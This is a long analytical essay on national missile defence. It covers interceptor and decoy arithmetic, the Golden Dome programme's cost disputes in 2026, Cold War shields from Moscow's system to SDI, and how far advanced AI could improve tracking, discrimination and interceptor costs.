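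These missiles travelled about 1,000 kilometres at about 3 kilometres per second, whereas an ICBM's warhead covers 10,000 kilometres or more at over 7 kilometres per second. Iron Dome, Patriot and two of Israel's other systems work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are useless, so their success doesn't show whether a defence could tell warheads from decoys in space. Even if Israel's best interception rate of 80% held against 400 nuclear warheads, 80 would get through.

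The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* also argues that these battles don't show a national shield would work. It isn't independent confirmation, because Laura Grego, research director of the organisation's Global Security Program, co-chaired the American Physical Society's panel. But the differences in speed, range and altitude are facts, and supporters of the Golden Dome programme can accept them and still argue for a limited defence.

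### How many interceptors would it take?

Suppose each interceptor has a probability *p* of destroying its target. If *n* interceptors go after one warhead, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that the warhead survives them all is

*q* = (1 − *p*)^*n*.

This is the leakage per warhead, and the chance of stopping all *N* warheads is (1 − *q*)^*N*, as before.

The American test record, taken at face value, gives each interceptor a 55% chance of destroying its target (*p* = 0.55). An attack with 400 warheads would use about a quarter of what Russia's ballistic missiles carry today, or about two-thirds of China's whole stockpile. For the defender to have a 90% chance of stopping all 400, each warhead's chance of getting through must be no more than about 1 in 3,800. That takes eleven interceptors per warhead, or 4,400 in total. The last column of the table adds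 a 5% chance of a fault that all the interceptors share.

| Shots per warhead | Interceptors | Chance of stopping all 400 | The same, with a 5% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 3,200 | 51% | 48% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 87% | 83% |
| 11 | 4,400 | 94% | 89% |
| 12 | 4,800 | 97% | 92% |
| 20 | 8,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

If each warhead travels with ten decoys that the defender can't tell from the real thing, the defender has 4,400 objects to shoot at. Firing eleven shots at each would take 48,400 interceptors. At $70 million apiece, they would cost $3.4 trillion, compared with about $308 billion without decoys. The attacker's only added expense is 4,000 decoys, some of which may be balloons.

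Better interceptors would help, but less than better discrimination. If *p* rose to 0.9, a defender would need four shots per object, or 1,600 interceptors without decoys and 17,600 with them. If that defender couldn't recognise decoys, it would need four times as many interceptors as a defender with today's interceptors and perfect discrimination.

A defender could save interceptors by firing, checking the result and firing again only at whatever survived. Two shots with *p* = 0.55 destroy about 80% of warheads, so most of the eleven interceptors would go unused. The midcourse phase may be long enough for more than one attempt, though hardly for eleven. But the defender must know whether the object it destroyed was a warhead. The American Physical Society doubts that present sensors could reliably confirm this, and the ground-based system has never tried the method in a test.

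The shared fault is a different kind of problem. It could be a design flaw in every kill vehicle, a decoy that fools them all, or the loss of a radar on which they all depend. If such a fault has a 5% chance of defeating the whole defence, the chance of stopping every warhead is

0.95 × (1 − *q*)^*N*,

which can never exceed 95%, however many interceptors the defender builds. The 5% here is only an illustration. For a system that has never faced realistic decoys, a planner might reasonably assume a much higher figure. More interceptors of the same kind can't reduce it. Realistic testing could, and so could separate layers of defence that don't depend on the same sensors or fail for the same reasons.

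### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome is meant to have several such layers. As of October 2026, it is mostly a plan to connect existing defences and a contest to develop new ones. According to the Arms Control Association, General Guetlein said in September that the 2028 stage would focus on integrating existing US defences. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

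An American Physical Society panel found widespread agreement that lasers able to disable an ICBM in its boost phase would not be feasible within the panel's 15-year horizon. A laser of about 3 megawatts might do it from up to 600 kilometres away, according to the panel, if it could stay focused on a liquid-fuelled missile for 5 to 20 seconds. The US Navy's current ship-based laser produces 60 kilowatts, a fiftieth of that power.

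Space-based interceptors are further along. Twelve companies are competing to develop them under agreements worth up to $3.2 billion. In August 2026, Guetlein announced that all twelve had passed the first of four tests. That test covered designs and components on the ground. Flight tests begin in 2027, and the companies must then show that their interceptors work in space and as part of the wider system. ExecutiveGov's *Gen. Guetlein* quotes him as saying that his office will wait until after all four tests to decide whether the interceptors are affordable and can be built in quantity. The Space Force hopes to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028, according to *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome*.

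Golden Dome's funding is uncertain. Guetlein said in August that it had already committed 90% of its money (Aerospace America, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, 2026). The administration wants another $17.5 billion for 2027, but only about $400 million is in the Pentagon's regular budget. The rest depends on a separate spending bill, and in September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that this money was unlikely to come through.

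President Trump first said Golden Dome would cost $175 billion, and the Pentagon now says $185 billion over ten years. But the CBO estimated that a system that would carry out the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. David Mosher, the CBO's director of national security analysis, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office sized that system for a fairly large North Korean attack or a modest Russian or Chinese one (*Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*).

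Space-based interceptors account for $743 billion of the CBO's total. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the office's reasoning. The office wanted two shots at each of ten missiles, so it needed 20 interceptors in range at all times. It calculated that this would take 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for every one in range. The thin air at that altitude drags satellites down within about five years, so the United States would have to build roughly 30,000 over two decades, at an average of $22 million each. Launch accounts for less than 5% of the cost, so cheaper rockets alone would save little.

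The figure of 7,800 is optimistic compared with the American Physical Society's figures for solid-fuelled missiles. Stein and colleagues suspect that the CBO assumed interceptors would fire about 15 seconds after a launch, although its report doesn't say so.

Guetlein rejects the CBO's estimate. "They're not estimating what we're building," he said in May (Breaking Defense, *CBO's $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate based on bad data*, 2026). He argued that the office had taken older, labour-intensive technology from early-2000s studies and multiplied it to cover the whole country. Defense One (2026) reported that he also told a conference that the office had never asked what he was building, and that he had kept the details secret because of the threat from foreign intelligence.

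Mosher gave a different account in August, saying in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026) that his office had asked for briefings and Guetlein's office had refused. But he agrees that the two sides are pricing different things, since the CBO estimated the cost of the president's order, not the Pentagon's plan. According to the CBO's report, the Pentagon's system may be smaller, part of its funding may come from other budgets, or both.

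Outsiders can't settle this dispute while the design is secret. Guetlein may be right that his system will be much cheaper, but a lower price would not mean it could stop a large attack. The system's first stage has a limited purpose, and he has admitted that space-based interceptors might be unaffordable.

The cost-exchange ratio is the more serious difficulty. An American Physical Society panel put the initial cost of 5,500 orbiting interceptors, enough for ten Hwasong-15s, at $100 billion to $180 billion. North Korea could add another missile for about $20 million, and the United States would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much to counter it. The panel acknowledges that commercial companies now build and launch satellites for far less than its estimate assumes, perhaps a tenth as much or less, but doubts that the Pentagon could save as much on a weapon that has to be extremely reliable.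 Even with a tenfold saving, the United States would still have to spend about 100 times as much as North Korea for each added missile.

### The case for building it anyway

The Atlantic Council argues that the United States needs a broader defence because its present one relies on technology from the 1990s and early 2000s and was designed for a smaller North Korean threat. The Defense Intelligence Agency expects North Korea to have 50 ICBMs by 2035. Supporters also say that a comprehensive shield is more achievable now than when President Reagan proposed one in the 1980s. SpaceX's Starlink network, with more than 10,000 satellites in orbit, partly supports this claim. A constellation of 7,800 interceptors no longer seems far-fetched, though a communications satellite is much simpler than an interceptor.

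General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, said in 2025 that he was "pretty convinced" American industry could solve the technical problems. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* blames politics for the present weakness, arguing that administrations and Congresses kept changing their priorities and funding. This could explain why the United States has 44 ground-based interceptors and not several hundred. The American Physical Society's panel also criticises the politics, but says that political pressure repeatedly pushed programmes ahead before engineers had solved the main problems. President George W. Bush, for example, ordered the ground-based system to be deployed by 2004, and most of its interceptors went into their silos before their design had passed an interception test.

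Steadier funding would pay for more interceptors and tests, but it would not alone enable the defender to identify which balloon holds the warhead. Supporters can reasonably argue that some protection against a few missiles with simple decoys is better than none. But even that may require more than the system the CBO priced. That system's space layer could engage ten missiles at once, so if North Korea had 50 and fired them together, the lower layers would have to stop the other 40.

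## What happened when states built missile shields before?

North Korea would not be the first state to build more missiles than a shield aimed at it could stop. The Soviet Union and the United States both deployed missile defences during the Cold War, and the United States has made two more attempts since 1983. None of these efforts made a rival's missiles obsolete, but they are the best evidence of how long a shield takes to build and how long a rival takes to counter it.

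### The defence around Moscow

The Soviet Union began building the world's first working missile defence in 1962 or 1963. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002), the Soviets planned eight complexes around Moscow, with 16 interceptors each, to stop an attack by six to eight ICBMs. An attack of that size was plausible when engineers conceived the system in 1959. Each interceptor carried a nuclear warhead of several megatons, so it only had to explode near its target. A few entered service in November 1967. By 1970 Moscow had 64 interceptors, half the planned number, and the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs.

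Soviet officials did not expect much of the system. According to an internal memo from 1985, translated in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Very Modest Expectations* (2012), an improved version could stop one missile, and only from some directions. Its replacement, then under construction, was supposed to stop one or two. The radars were a particular weakness because nuclear explosions, including those of Moscow's own interceptors, could blind them.

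American planners were cautious about Soviet missile defences. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2004), Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Robert Norris describe a US strike plan that took effect on 1 January 1968, about two months after the first Soviet interceptors entered service. It set aside more than 100 Minuteman missiles, about a tenth of the American ICBM force, to destroy those defences. Kristensen and his co-authors estimate that the plan assigned eight one-megaton warheads to each interceptor site, when about two would have been enough against an undefended site. They also think some of the missiles were meant for a separate network in the north-west of the Soviet Union, which the CIA doubted could stop ballistic missiles.

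The overestimate lasted for decades. In 1987 a Pentagon official told Congress that a small number of Minuteman missiles with good decoys could get through Moscow's defences. Yet Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) reports that planners later had 69 warheads aimed at the new Moscow radar alone. The overestimate persisted partly because nobody could measure how well the system would work. CIA analysts (1982) admitted to "major uncertainties in any prediction" of its performance, and planners who must be sure of destroying a target assume the worst.

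Assigning existing missiles to new targets was quick. The United States also changed the missiles, first by adding decoys and then by giving each missile several warheads that could strike different targets, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The Minuteman III, which carried up to three, entered service in 1970, and the submarine-launched Poseidon, which carried an average of ten, followed in 1971. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara wrote in late 1966, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, that these missiles were a hedge in case the Soviet Union built a full-scale missile defence and put MIRVs on its own large ICBMs. He thought the United States had to assume that Soviet defences would cover the major cities by the early 1970s. The Soviet Union never built such defences, but the United States deployed the extra warheads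 anyway.

Moscow's shield was a bigger problem for Britain. A British missile submarine carried 48 warheads, three on each of its 16 missiles, while Moscow had 64 interceptors. Kristensen and his co-authors think Britain may have had to commit every missile on a submarine to Moscow and its defences, leaving few for anything else. In 1972 the British government decided to develop an upgrade called Chevaline, with decoys and with warheads that could manoeuvre and withstand the radiation from a nuclear interceptor. It entered service in 1982, by which time the Soviet Union had removed half the interceptors. So even a shield that the Soviet Union expected to stop one missile restricted a small nuclear power's options for more than a decade.

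### McNamara's case against a large shield

The United States had been developing its own defence, Nike-Zeus, since 1955. In 1959 the Army wanted to deploy it for $13 billion to $14 billion, but President Eisenhower refused. Nike-Zeus's radars turned mechanically to follow each target, so a large attack would have overwhelmed them. Its interceptors were so slow that they had to launch before the atmosphere had stripped away the decoys. McNamara replaced Nike-Zeus with Nike-X, which had radars that steered their beams electronically and two kinds of nuclear interceptor. Spartan would attack warheads in space, and the very fast Sprint would intercept any that reached the atmosphere.

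By 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy Nike-X. In a memo to President Johnson, McNamara compared two versions of the system. Both covered the whole country with Spartans and added Sprints around the largest cities. He estimated how many Americans would die in 1976 if the Soviet Union struck first.

| American defence | Investment cost | Deaths if the Soviet Union does not respond | Deaths if it adds mobile ICBMs |
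|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | – |
| Sprints at 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million (200 missiles added) |
| Sprints at 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million (650 missiles added) |

McNamara considered it virtually certain that the Soviet Union would respond to the larger shield. If the United States struck first, the shield would cut American deaths from the Soviet retaliation from 80 million to 5 million, and he expected Soviet leaders to plan for that case. He also warned that the costs could turn out 50 to 100 per cent higher, and that cities left out would demand protection.

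McNamara concluded that a large shield would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense". His own figures don't entirely support this. The larger shield would save 25 million lives even after the Soviet response, and a supporter of damage limitation would call that meaningful. But the figures are based on the assumption that the defence would work about as well as its engineers promised, and McNamara listed several reasons to doubt it, including decoys, blinded radars and the difficulty of writing software for every possible attack.

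His estimates of the cost-exchange ratio are more surprising, because they depend on how much damage the Soviet Union thought it had to threaten.

| American deaths the Soviet Union wants to be able to cause | American spending offset by each dollar of Soviet spending |
|---|---|
| 22 million | $4.00 |
| 33 million | $2.00 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $0.80 |
| 66 million | $0.60 |

In McNamara's analysis, whether offence was cheaper than defence depended on how many deaths a rival wanted to be able to threaten. A rival content with 22 million could cancel the shield for a quarter of what it cost, but one that insisted on 66 million would have to outspend the defender. His case also rested on his belief that the Soviet Union would pay whatever it took to keep its deterrent.

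McNamara made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit lunch in June 1967. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. That September, McNamara made the case publicly in San Francisco. He said that if the United States built a heavy shield, the Soviet Union would "so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage", according to the University of Toronto's *18 September 1967*. McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) also says that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons and that 400 would destroy over a third of the Soviet population. By that standard, a Soviet shield would have had to stop more than four-fifths of the alert force's weapons to weaken American deterrence.

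### Safeguard and the 1972 treaty

In the same speech, McNamara announced that the United States would build a missile defence after all, a light system called Sentinel. It was meant to defend against China, which did not yet have an ICBM. In his memo, he had estimated that such a system would cut American deaths from 5 million to zero if China had 25 missiles, and from 10 million to 1 million if it had 75. This was much more promising than defence against the Soviet Union, but the estimate was never tested.

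Johnson had overruled McNamara, partly because he feared that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM" (anti-ballistic missile) gap. Time's *The ABM* recalls that people joked at the time that Sentinel was a defence against Republicans. Many Americans did not want nuclear interceptors near their homes. In *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, Spinardi (2010) reports that critics called the sites "megaton magnets", arguing that they would attract Soviet warheads to nearby cities.

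President Nixon halted Sentinel in early 1969 and replaced it with Safeguard, which used much the same technology but would mainly protect ICBM silos. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told him that some supporters wanted only to protect the missiles, while others saw Safeguard as a first step towards a major defence of the population against the Soviet Union. Soviet planners could hardly have known which group would prevail. The Senate split 50–50 in a key vote that August, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie.

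The two governments then agreed to limit their shields. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two sites with a total of 200 interceptors, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site with 100. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow. The United States finished one Safeguard site in North Dakota, which became fully operational in the autumn of 1975. Congress almost immediately voted to close it, and the Army withdrew it from service in February 1976.

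Safeguard failed despite having working hardware. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1975* (1978) reports that 47 of Safeguard's 54 tests met their objectives, though none involved a real attack of the size it might have faced. Spinardi says the programme kept reasonably well to its budget and schedule. But it had cost nearly $6 billion, and the treaty allowed only one site. Schwartz (1997), in *Missile Defense*, quotes the House Appropriations Committee's conclusion that Soviet MIRVs would leave its protection of the Minuteman silos "essentially nullified".

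Sentinel and Safeguard may have been more useful as bargaining chips than as defences. *The Missing Card* quotes a RAND expert who told Time in 1967 that the United States had been "missing a card" and now had one. Dmitry Stefanovich writes in *The Indispensable Link* that both Moscow and Washington saw the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as stabilising.

The treaty did not remove the countermeasures, however. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) notes that the arms agreements of 1972 put no limit on MIRVs. By the mid-1970s, American ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads, and Soviet MIRVs had begun to make Americans fear for their silos. Both governments therefore faced far more warheads than before they tried missile defence, even though they had nearly given it up.

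### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* says that recent experiments with beam weapons encouraged him. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers and particle beams that might hit missiles. Such beams travel at or near the speed of light, so distance would matter much less than for an interceptor.

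In 1987 an American Physical Society study group found that every candidate beam weapon needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. A commission in Moscow under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had reached a similar view, and told the Soviet defence industry that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000.

In 1985 Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, set three conditions for deploying a shield. It had to work, it had to survive a direct attack, and adding to it had to cost less than the rival would spend to overcome the addition (a cost-exchange ratio below one). By McNamara's figures, Nike-X would have met the cost condition only against a rival that insisted on being able to kill more than 44 million Americans. Moscow's shield also failed the second condition, because American planners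 could target its unprotected radars.

By the end of the 1980s, SDI had turned from beams to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit. Each would carry its own sensors and computer, so it could find and ram a missile without instructions from a vulnerable central station. This addressed Nitze's condition about survival. But the Soviet threat faded, President George H. W. Bush reduced the programme's aim to stopping limited attacks, and the Clinton administration ended it in 1993, before any of the interceptors reached orbit. Schwartz put total American spending on missile defence between 1983 and early 1997 at $51 billion in 1996 dollars.

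### How the Soviet Union responded

Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* reconstructs the Soviet side from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. Soviet leaders immediately accused Reagan of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. American intelligence similarly thought Moscow would have little confidence in Soviet defences against a full attack but would value them against retaliation weakened by a Soviet first strike.

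At first the Soviet defence industry proposed to copy SDI. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based defences and one on space weapons. Most of the projects already existed, and the design bureaus had used Reagan's speech to get more money for them. Their most ambitious product was Skif, a spacecraft meant to eventually carry a laser for attacking satellites. A test version launched in May 1987 failed to reach orbit because of a software error, and work on the next one had stopped by September.

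The Soviet leadership was by then more interested in countermeasures. In October 1986, two days after Reagan and Gorbachev failed to reach agreement at their summit in Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and industry for ways to defeat an American shield. They presented their plans in July 1987. These included:

- engines that would burn for a shorter time;
- missiles that rotated in flight or had heat-absorbing coatings, so that a laser could not burn through one spot;
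- a missile that would split into as many as eight or ten separately powered upper stages early in flight, giving the defender several targets instead of one;
- new decoys, manoeuvring warheads, and warheads that glided through the atmosphere for most of the journey;
- weapons to destroy the satellites on which the American defence would depend.

Podvig says most of these countermeasures used proven technology and were relatively cheap. They were also mostly contingency plans. In 1990 the Soviet Union flight-tested a glide vehicle twice and one new anti-satellite interceptor, but it never implemented the package for protecting its missiles, which it didn't need because the United States had no shield for them to penetrate. Podvig argues that simply having the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI in 1987 and proceed with arms reductions.

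Some American writers believe that SDI helped win the Cold War by drawing the Soviet Union into a contest its economy could not afford. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has long felt that it played some role, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig finds no evidence that SDI added measurably to Soviet military spending, because few of the projects were new and most never went beyond paper. His evidence is strong on what officials planned and spent, but weaker on what Soviet leaders privately feared. At Reykjavik, they were worried enough to withdraw far-reaching offers on offensive weapons when Reagan refused to limit SDI. In an earlier article, Podvig (2013) calls the programme counterproductive even as a bargaining chip.

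### After the treaty

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build a national missile defence against states such as North Korea. Officials expected little reaction from Moscow. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate in July 2001 that there would be "no incentive for Russia to spend scarce resources" on overcoming the shield. He also said China would continue to modernise its forces whether or not the United States built one.

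Feith had a reasonable case. The plan was for ten interceptors by the end of 2004 and up to 100 in later years, and Russia had thousands of warheads. But in February 2004 Russia again tested the glide vehicle from the 1980s and presented it as part of its response. In 2018 President Putin announced a set of new weapons. War on the Rocks describes four of them:

- Sarmat, a heavy ICBM with enough range to approach the United States from the south;
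- Avangard, a glide vehicle that can manoeuvre around defences;
- Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile;
- Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone for attacking coastal cities.

Russia's defence ministry said the first Avangards entered service in December 2019.

The War on the Rocks article, which argues against Golden Dome, treats these weapons as a direct response to the American withdrawal. Putin said the same, but he had an interest in blaming Washington. Russia needed a successor to its ageing Soviet heavy missile anyway, and the glide vehicle dates from 1987, well before the withdrawal. Still, Burevestnik and Poseidon look like insurance against what the American system might become, since Russia could already overwhelm its few dozen interceptors. MIRVs were similar insurance against a nationwide Soviet shield.

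### Which side was faster?

The table counts both periods from the start of each shield programme.

| Shield | Years until in service | Years until the rival's countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| First Moscow system (construction from 1962–63) | about 5 | about 8 for American MIRVs; about 20 for Chevaline |
| Safeguard (announced 1969) | 6 (20 from the start of Nike-Zeus) | 6 or fewer for Soviet MIRVs |
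| Second Moscow system (approved 1978) | 17 | none, since American MIRVs and decoys were already in service |
| Strategic Defense Initiative (1983) | never | 4 for an approved plan; 7 for the first flight tests |
| American ground-based system (decision to deploy, 2002) | 2 | 17 for Avangard |

These dates don't support the common assumption that countermeasures always arrive quickly. Moscow's first interceptors were in service nearly three years before the first American MIRVs, and the American ground-based system was in service for 15 years before Russia's Avangard glide vehicle. Neither gap gave the shield's owner a usable window, because its rival already had enough missiles to overwhelm the shield. The dates are not perfectly comparable. For example, the United States had been developing its ground-based system for years before 2002, and Russia had been working on glide vehicles for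 even longer.

If AI enabled a state to build a shield within two years that could stop an existing arsenal, a rival that developed new missiles no faster than states did in the past would be too late. It would have to depend on measures it could take within months, as the United States did when it reassigned its Minutemen, or on countermeasures it had begun before the shield was finished. States have usually begun countermeasures early. McNamara approved work on MIRVs before Moscow had any interceptors in service, and the Soviet Union planned its response to SDI while SDI was still a research programme.

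### Would better technology have changed the outcome?

Someone who expects superintelligence to produce a working shield can reply that these failures reflect only the builders' technology and budgets. Moscow's radars turned mechanically, SDI's lasers were at least a hundred times too weak, and the software that worried McNamara had to run on 1960s computers. Nike-X did overcome some limits of this kind, solving within a few years problems that had made Nike-Zeus hopeless. The treaty also kept both sides from finding out what a larger shield could do, so one site in North Dakota is a poor test of a national defence.

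The reply is fair, but Safeguard does not fit it well. The equipment largely worked as intended and the money was available, but Congress still closed the system because the treaty kept it small and the Soviet Union could add warheads. A technological lead did not guarantee an advantage either. In 1988 the Pentagon estimated that Soviet research on missile defence was about ten years behind American research. The Soviet Union could still plan cheap countermeasures, because it did not need to match American lasers to make its missiles harder to stop.

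In these cases, no leading state turned its research lead into a shield that could stop a large attack. But Aschenbrenner and others expect superintelligence to provide a lead much longer than ten years, and a fifty-year lead might turn out differently. McNamara remarked that if the United States had built Nike-Zeus in 1959, it would have had to tear out and replace most of it almost before it was operational. Faster research could make this problem worse. A state whose AI produced better designs every few months would have to decide when to stop improving the shield and start building it, and each delay would give its rival more time.

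## Which obstacles to missile defence could advanced AI remove?

A state with very capable AI could fairly quickly improve the software in its existing radars, satellites and interceptors. This could help with tracking, fire control and some of the work of recognising decoys. But the case for a national shield depends mainly on cheaper interceptors and new kinds of sensor. Any new hardware the AI invented would need factories to build it and often rockets to put it in orbit.

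### Tracking and fire control

Fire control means choosing which interceptor to launch at which target, and when. The Pentagon wants to automate much of it. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wants Golden Dome's open architecture to accommodate AI. Major General Mark Piper, of the joint American and Canadian air defence command, wants a network that can respond in milliseconds. In September 2026 General Guetlein said the programme had successfully tested its command-and-control system twice, according to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*. Because the design is secret, outsiders can't tell how much of this work AI already does.

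Much stronger AI might save seconds, which matter most in the boost phase. In the American Physical Society's model, a defender needs 65 seconds to detect a North Korean Hwasong-15 and work out its path. By the geometry Stein and colleagues describe, cutting that time to 35 seconds would extend an orbiting interceptor's reach by about 15%. The defender would then need about 300 interceptors in orbit for each missile instead of 400. Saving 30 seconds against the faster-burning Hwasong-18 would reduce the number more, from 1,600 to about 950.

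But some of that delay is unavoidable, because a missile has to fly some distance before anyone can predict its path. Even if interceptors could set off at the moment of launch, the defender would need about 230 in orbit for each Hwasong-15, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth, however good the software.

The midcourse phase allows more time, but the hardware limits what software can do. Today's kill vehicles can receive only limited data from the ground, so a better analysis of the radar data might not reach them in a usable form. Gliding warheads that manoeuvre in the upper atmosphere are harder to follow with ground radar, and the United States is building satellites to track them.

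### Telling warheads from decoys

Suppose a radar is tracking eleven objects, of which one is a warhead and ten are decoys. The odds against any one of them being the warhead are 10 to 1. Bayes's rule gives the odds after the radar has measured a signal:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a warhead gives this signal ÷ chance that a decoy gives it).

Suppose the odds that an object is a warhead are 10 to 1 against. If the object gives a signal that warheads give 100 times as often as decoys do, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour. Real decoys probably differ a little from warheads in how they cool or wobble, and stronger AI might find differences that today's software misses. But if an attacker hides the warhead in a balloon and makes the empty balloons behave in the same way, both are equally likely to give any signal, so the odds stay at 10 to 1 against however good the software is.

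The AI would also have to learn what the rival's decoys look like, and the rival controls most of the evidence. The rival could use one kind of decoy in flight tests that others can observe and save another for war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) explains that an adversary can craft inputs that a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, misidentifies with high confidence, or can poison the data from which the network learns. The paper reports that the first problem had no known solution. It is old by the standards of AI, but a more capable system would still have to rely on data that the enemy can manipulate.

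Mistakes would also be dangerous. If the software wrongly dismissed just 1% of warheads as decoys, an average of four warheads would get through in a 400-warhead attack, even if the interceptors never missed. The chance of stopping all 400 would be 0.99^400, or less than 2%.

New hardware could produce evidence that passive sensors can't. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's longer essay on the subject of his 2026 article, favours using lasers to sort warheads from decoys. A laser pulse would vaporise a thin layer of an object's surface, and the escaping vapour would push the object slightly off course. A light balloon would move much more than a heavy warhead. This takes less energy than destroying a missile, and Lockheed Martin built a 300-kilowatt solid-state laser in 2023.

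The rival could respond with heavier decoys, which might still deceive the defence but would use up payload that could otherwise carry warheads. The defender would still have to put enough lasers in orbit, or on the ground with mirrors in orbit, and show that they could hit and measure thousands of small objects within 20 to 30 minutes.

### Designing a better interceptor

AI already writes software well, but Pimpale considers today's models poor at physical reasoning and hardware design. He blames a lack of training data and expects AI companies to fix this once doing so is profitable. In a later article, he notes that Anthropic has demonstrated 3D modelling with Claude Fable 5.

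Improving kill vehicles would be a good first use of advanced AI. The designs in the present American system date from the 1990s, and much of their performance depends on software. New guidance software might raise the hit rate of interceptors already in their silos, though only as far as their sensors and thrusters allow. A new kill vehicle could also be much lighter. One Pentagon programme explored designs weighing as little as 10 pounds, light enough that a single rocket might carry dozens.

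Pimpale imagines hundreds of rockets with tens of kill vehicles each, and thinks it "highly likely" that they could stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads apiece. At today's 55% hit rate, the defender would need eleven shots per warhead, or about 3,500 kill vehicles for all 320 warheads, which fits his plan. If each warhead came with ten convincing decoys, the defender would need nearly 39,000 kill vehicles, or about 1,300 rockets carrying 30 each.

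Orbiting interceptors could shrink as well. An opinion piece in Aerospace America objects to the use of a 2004 estimate that each would weigh 900 kilograms, arguing that small satellites can now do much of the work of large ones. But most of an interceptor's weight is fuel, and the rocket equation determines how much it needs:

starting mass ÷ final mass = *e*^(Δ*v* ÷ *v*_e),

where Δ*v* is the speed the rocket must gain and *v*_e is the speed of its exhaust. A typical solid-fuel rocket's exhaust leaves at about 2.8 kilometres per second. To gain 4 kilometres per second, it must start a little over four times as heavy as it finishes. To gain 8, it must start more than seventeen times as heavy. Lighter electronics would make the whole interceptor smaller, but AI can't do much about the energy in chemical fuel.

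### Pimpale's argument about cost

Pimpale thinks missile defence has failed because it costs too much, and that no law of physics prevents it. The defender loses if stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but would win if AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million.

He expects something like this by the mid-2030s, because he thinks most of the cost of aerospace hardware comes from mental work, such as engineering, management, and writing contracts and documentation. AI that could do this work would make the hardware much cheaper, even without better robots. The cost of military hardware might fall even more, since much of its extra cost comes from paperwork and from hiring people with security clearances, whereas an AI would have to be cleared only once.

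As evidence, he cites a 2021 article by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues that scores industries by their exposure to AI. Aerospace manufacturing scores 0.519, higher than about 70% of industries and about the same as real estate. This supports the claim that AI could do much of the work, but an exposure score doesn't measure how far costs would fall.

His other evidence comes from the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two companies that launch small rockets.

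| Type of spending | Share of the total | What it mostly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Engineers' pay and analysis, with some fuel, test sites and hardware |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, production engineers, materials and bought-in parts |

If AI did all the research, development, sales and administration at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three, because the cost of revenues would remain. To reach Pimpale's tenfold reduction, the cost of revenues would also have to fall by about 70% to 80%.

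Pimpale has a reasonable answer to part of this. The cost of revenues includes more engineers and many bought-in parts, and the price of those parts includes their makers' own research. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Suppose the cost of revenues is 40% of spending, half of it goes on parts, and the suppliers have the same cost structure and pass on all their savings. If *x* is the fraction of the original cost that remains, then

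*x* = 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5*x*),

which gives *x* = 0.25, a fourfold reduction. To get to tenfold, parts would have to make up at least five-sixths of the cost of revenues, or AI would have to save much of the remaining production cost as well.

The same saving could also be counted twice. Star trackers are expensive partly because companies have to spread the cost of research and testing over few sales. A state that ordered 100,000 interceptors would spread its research costs over all of them, with or without AI. Most of the cost per interceptor would then probably be materials and production, where Pimpale's argument is weakest. Accounts from two companies that make rockets in small numbers are therefore weak evidence of how much AI would save in mass production.

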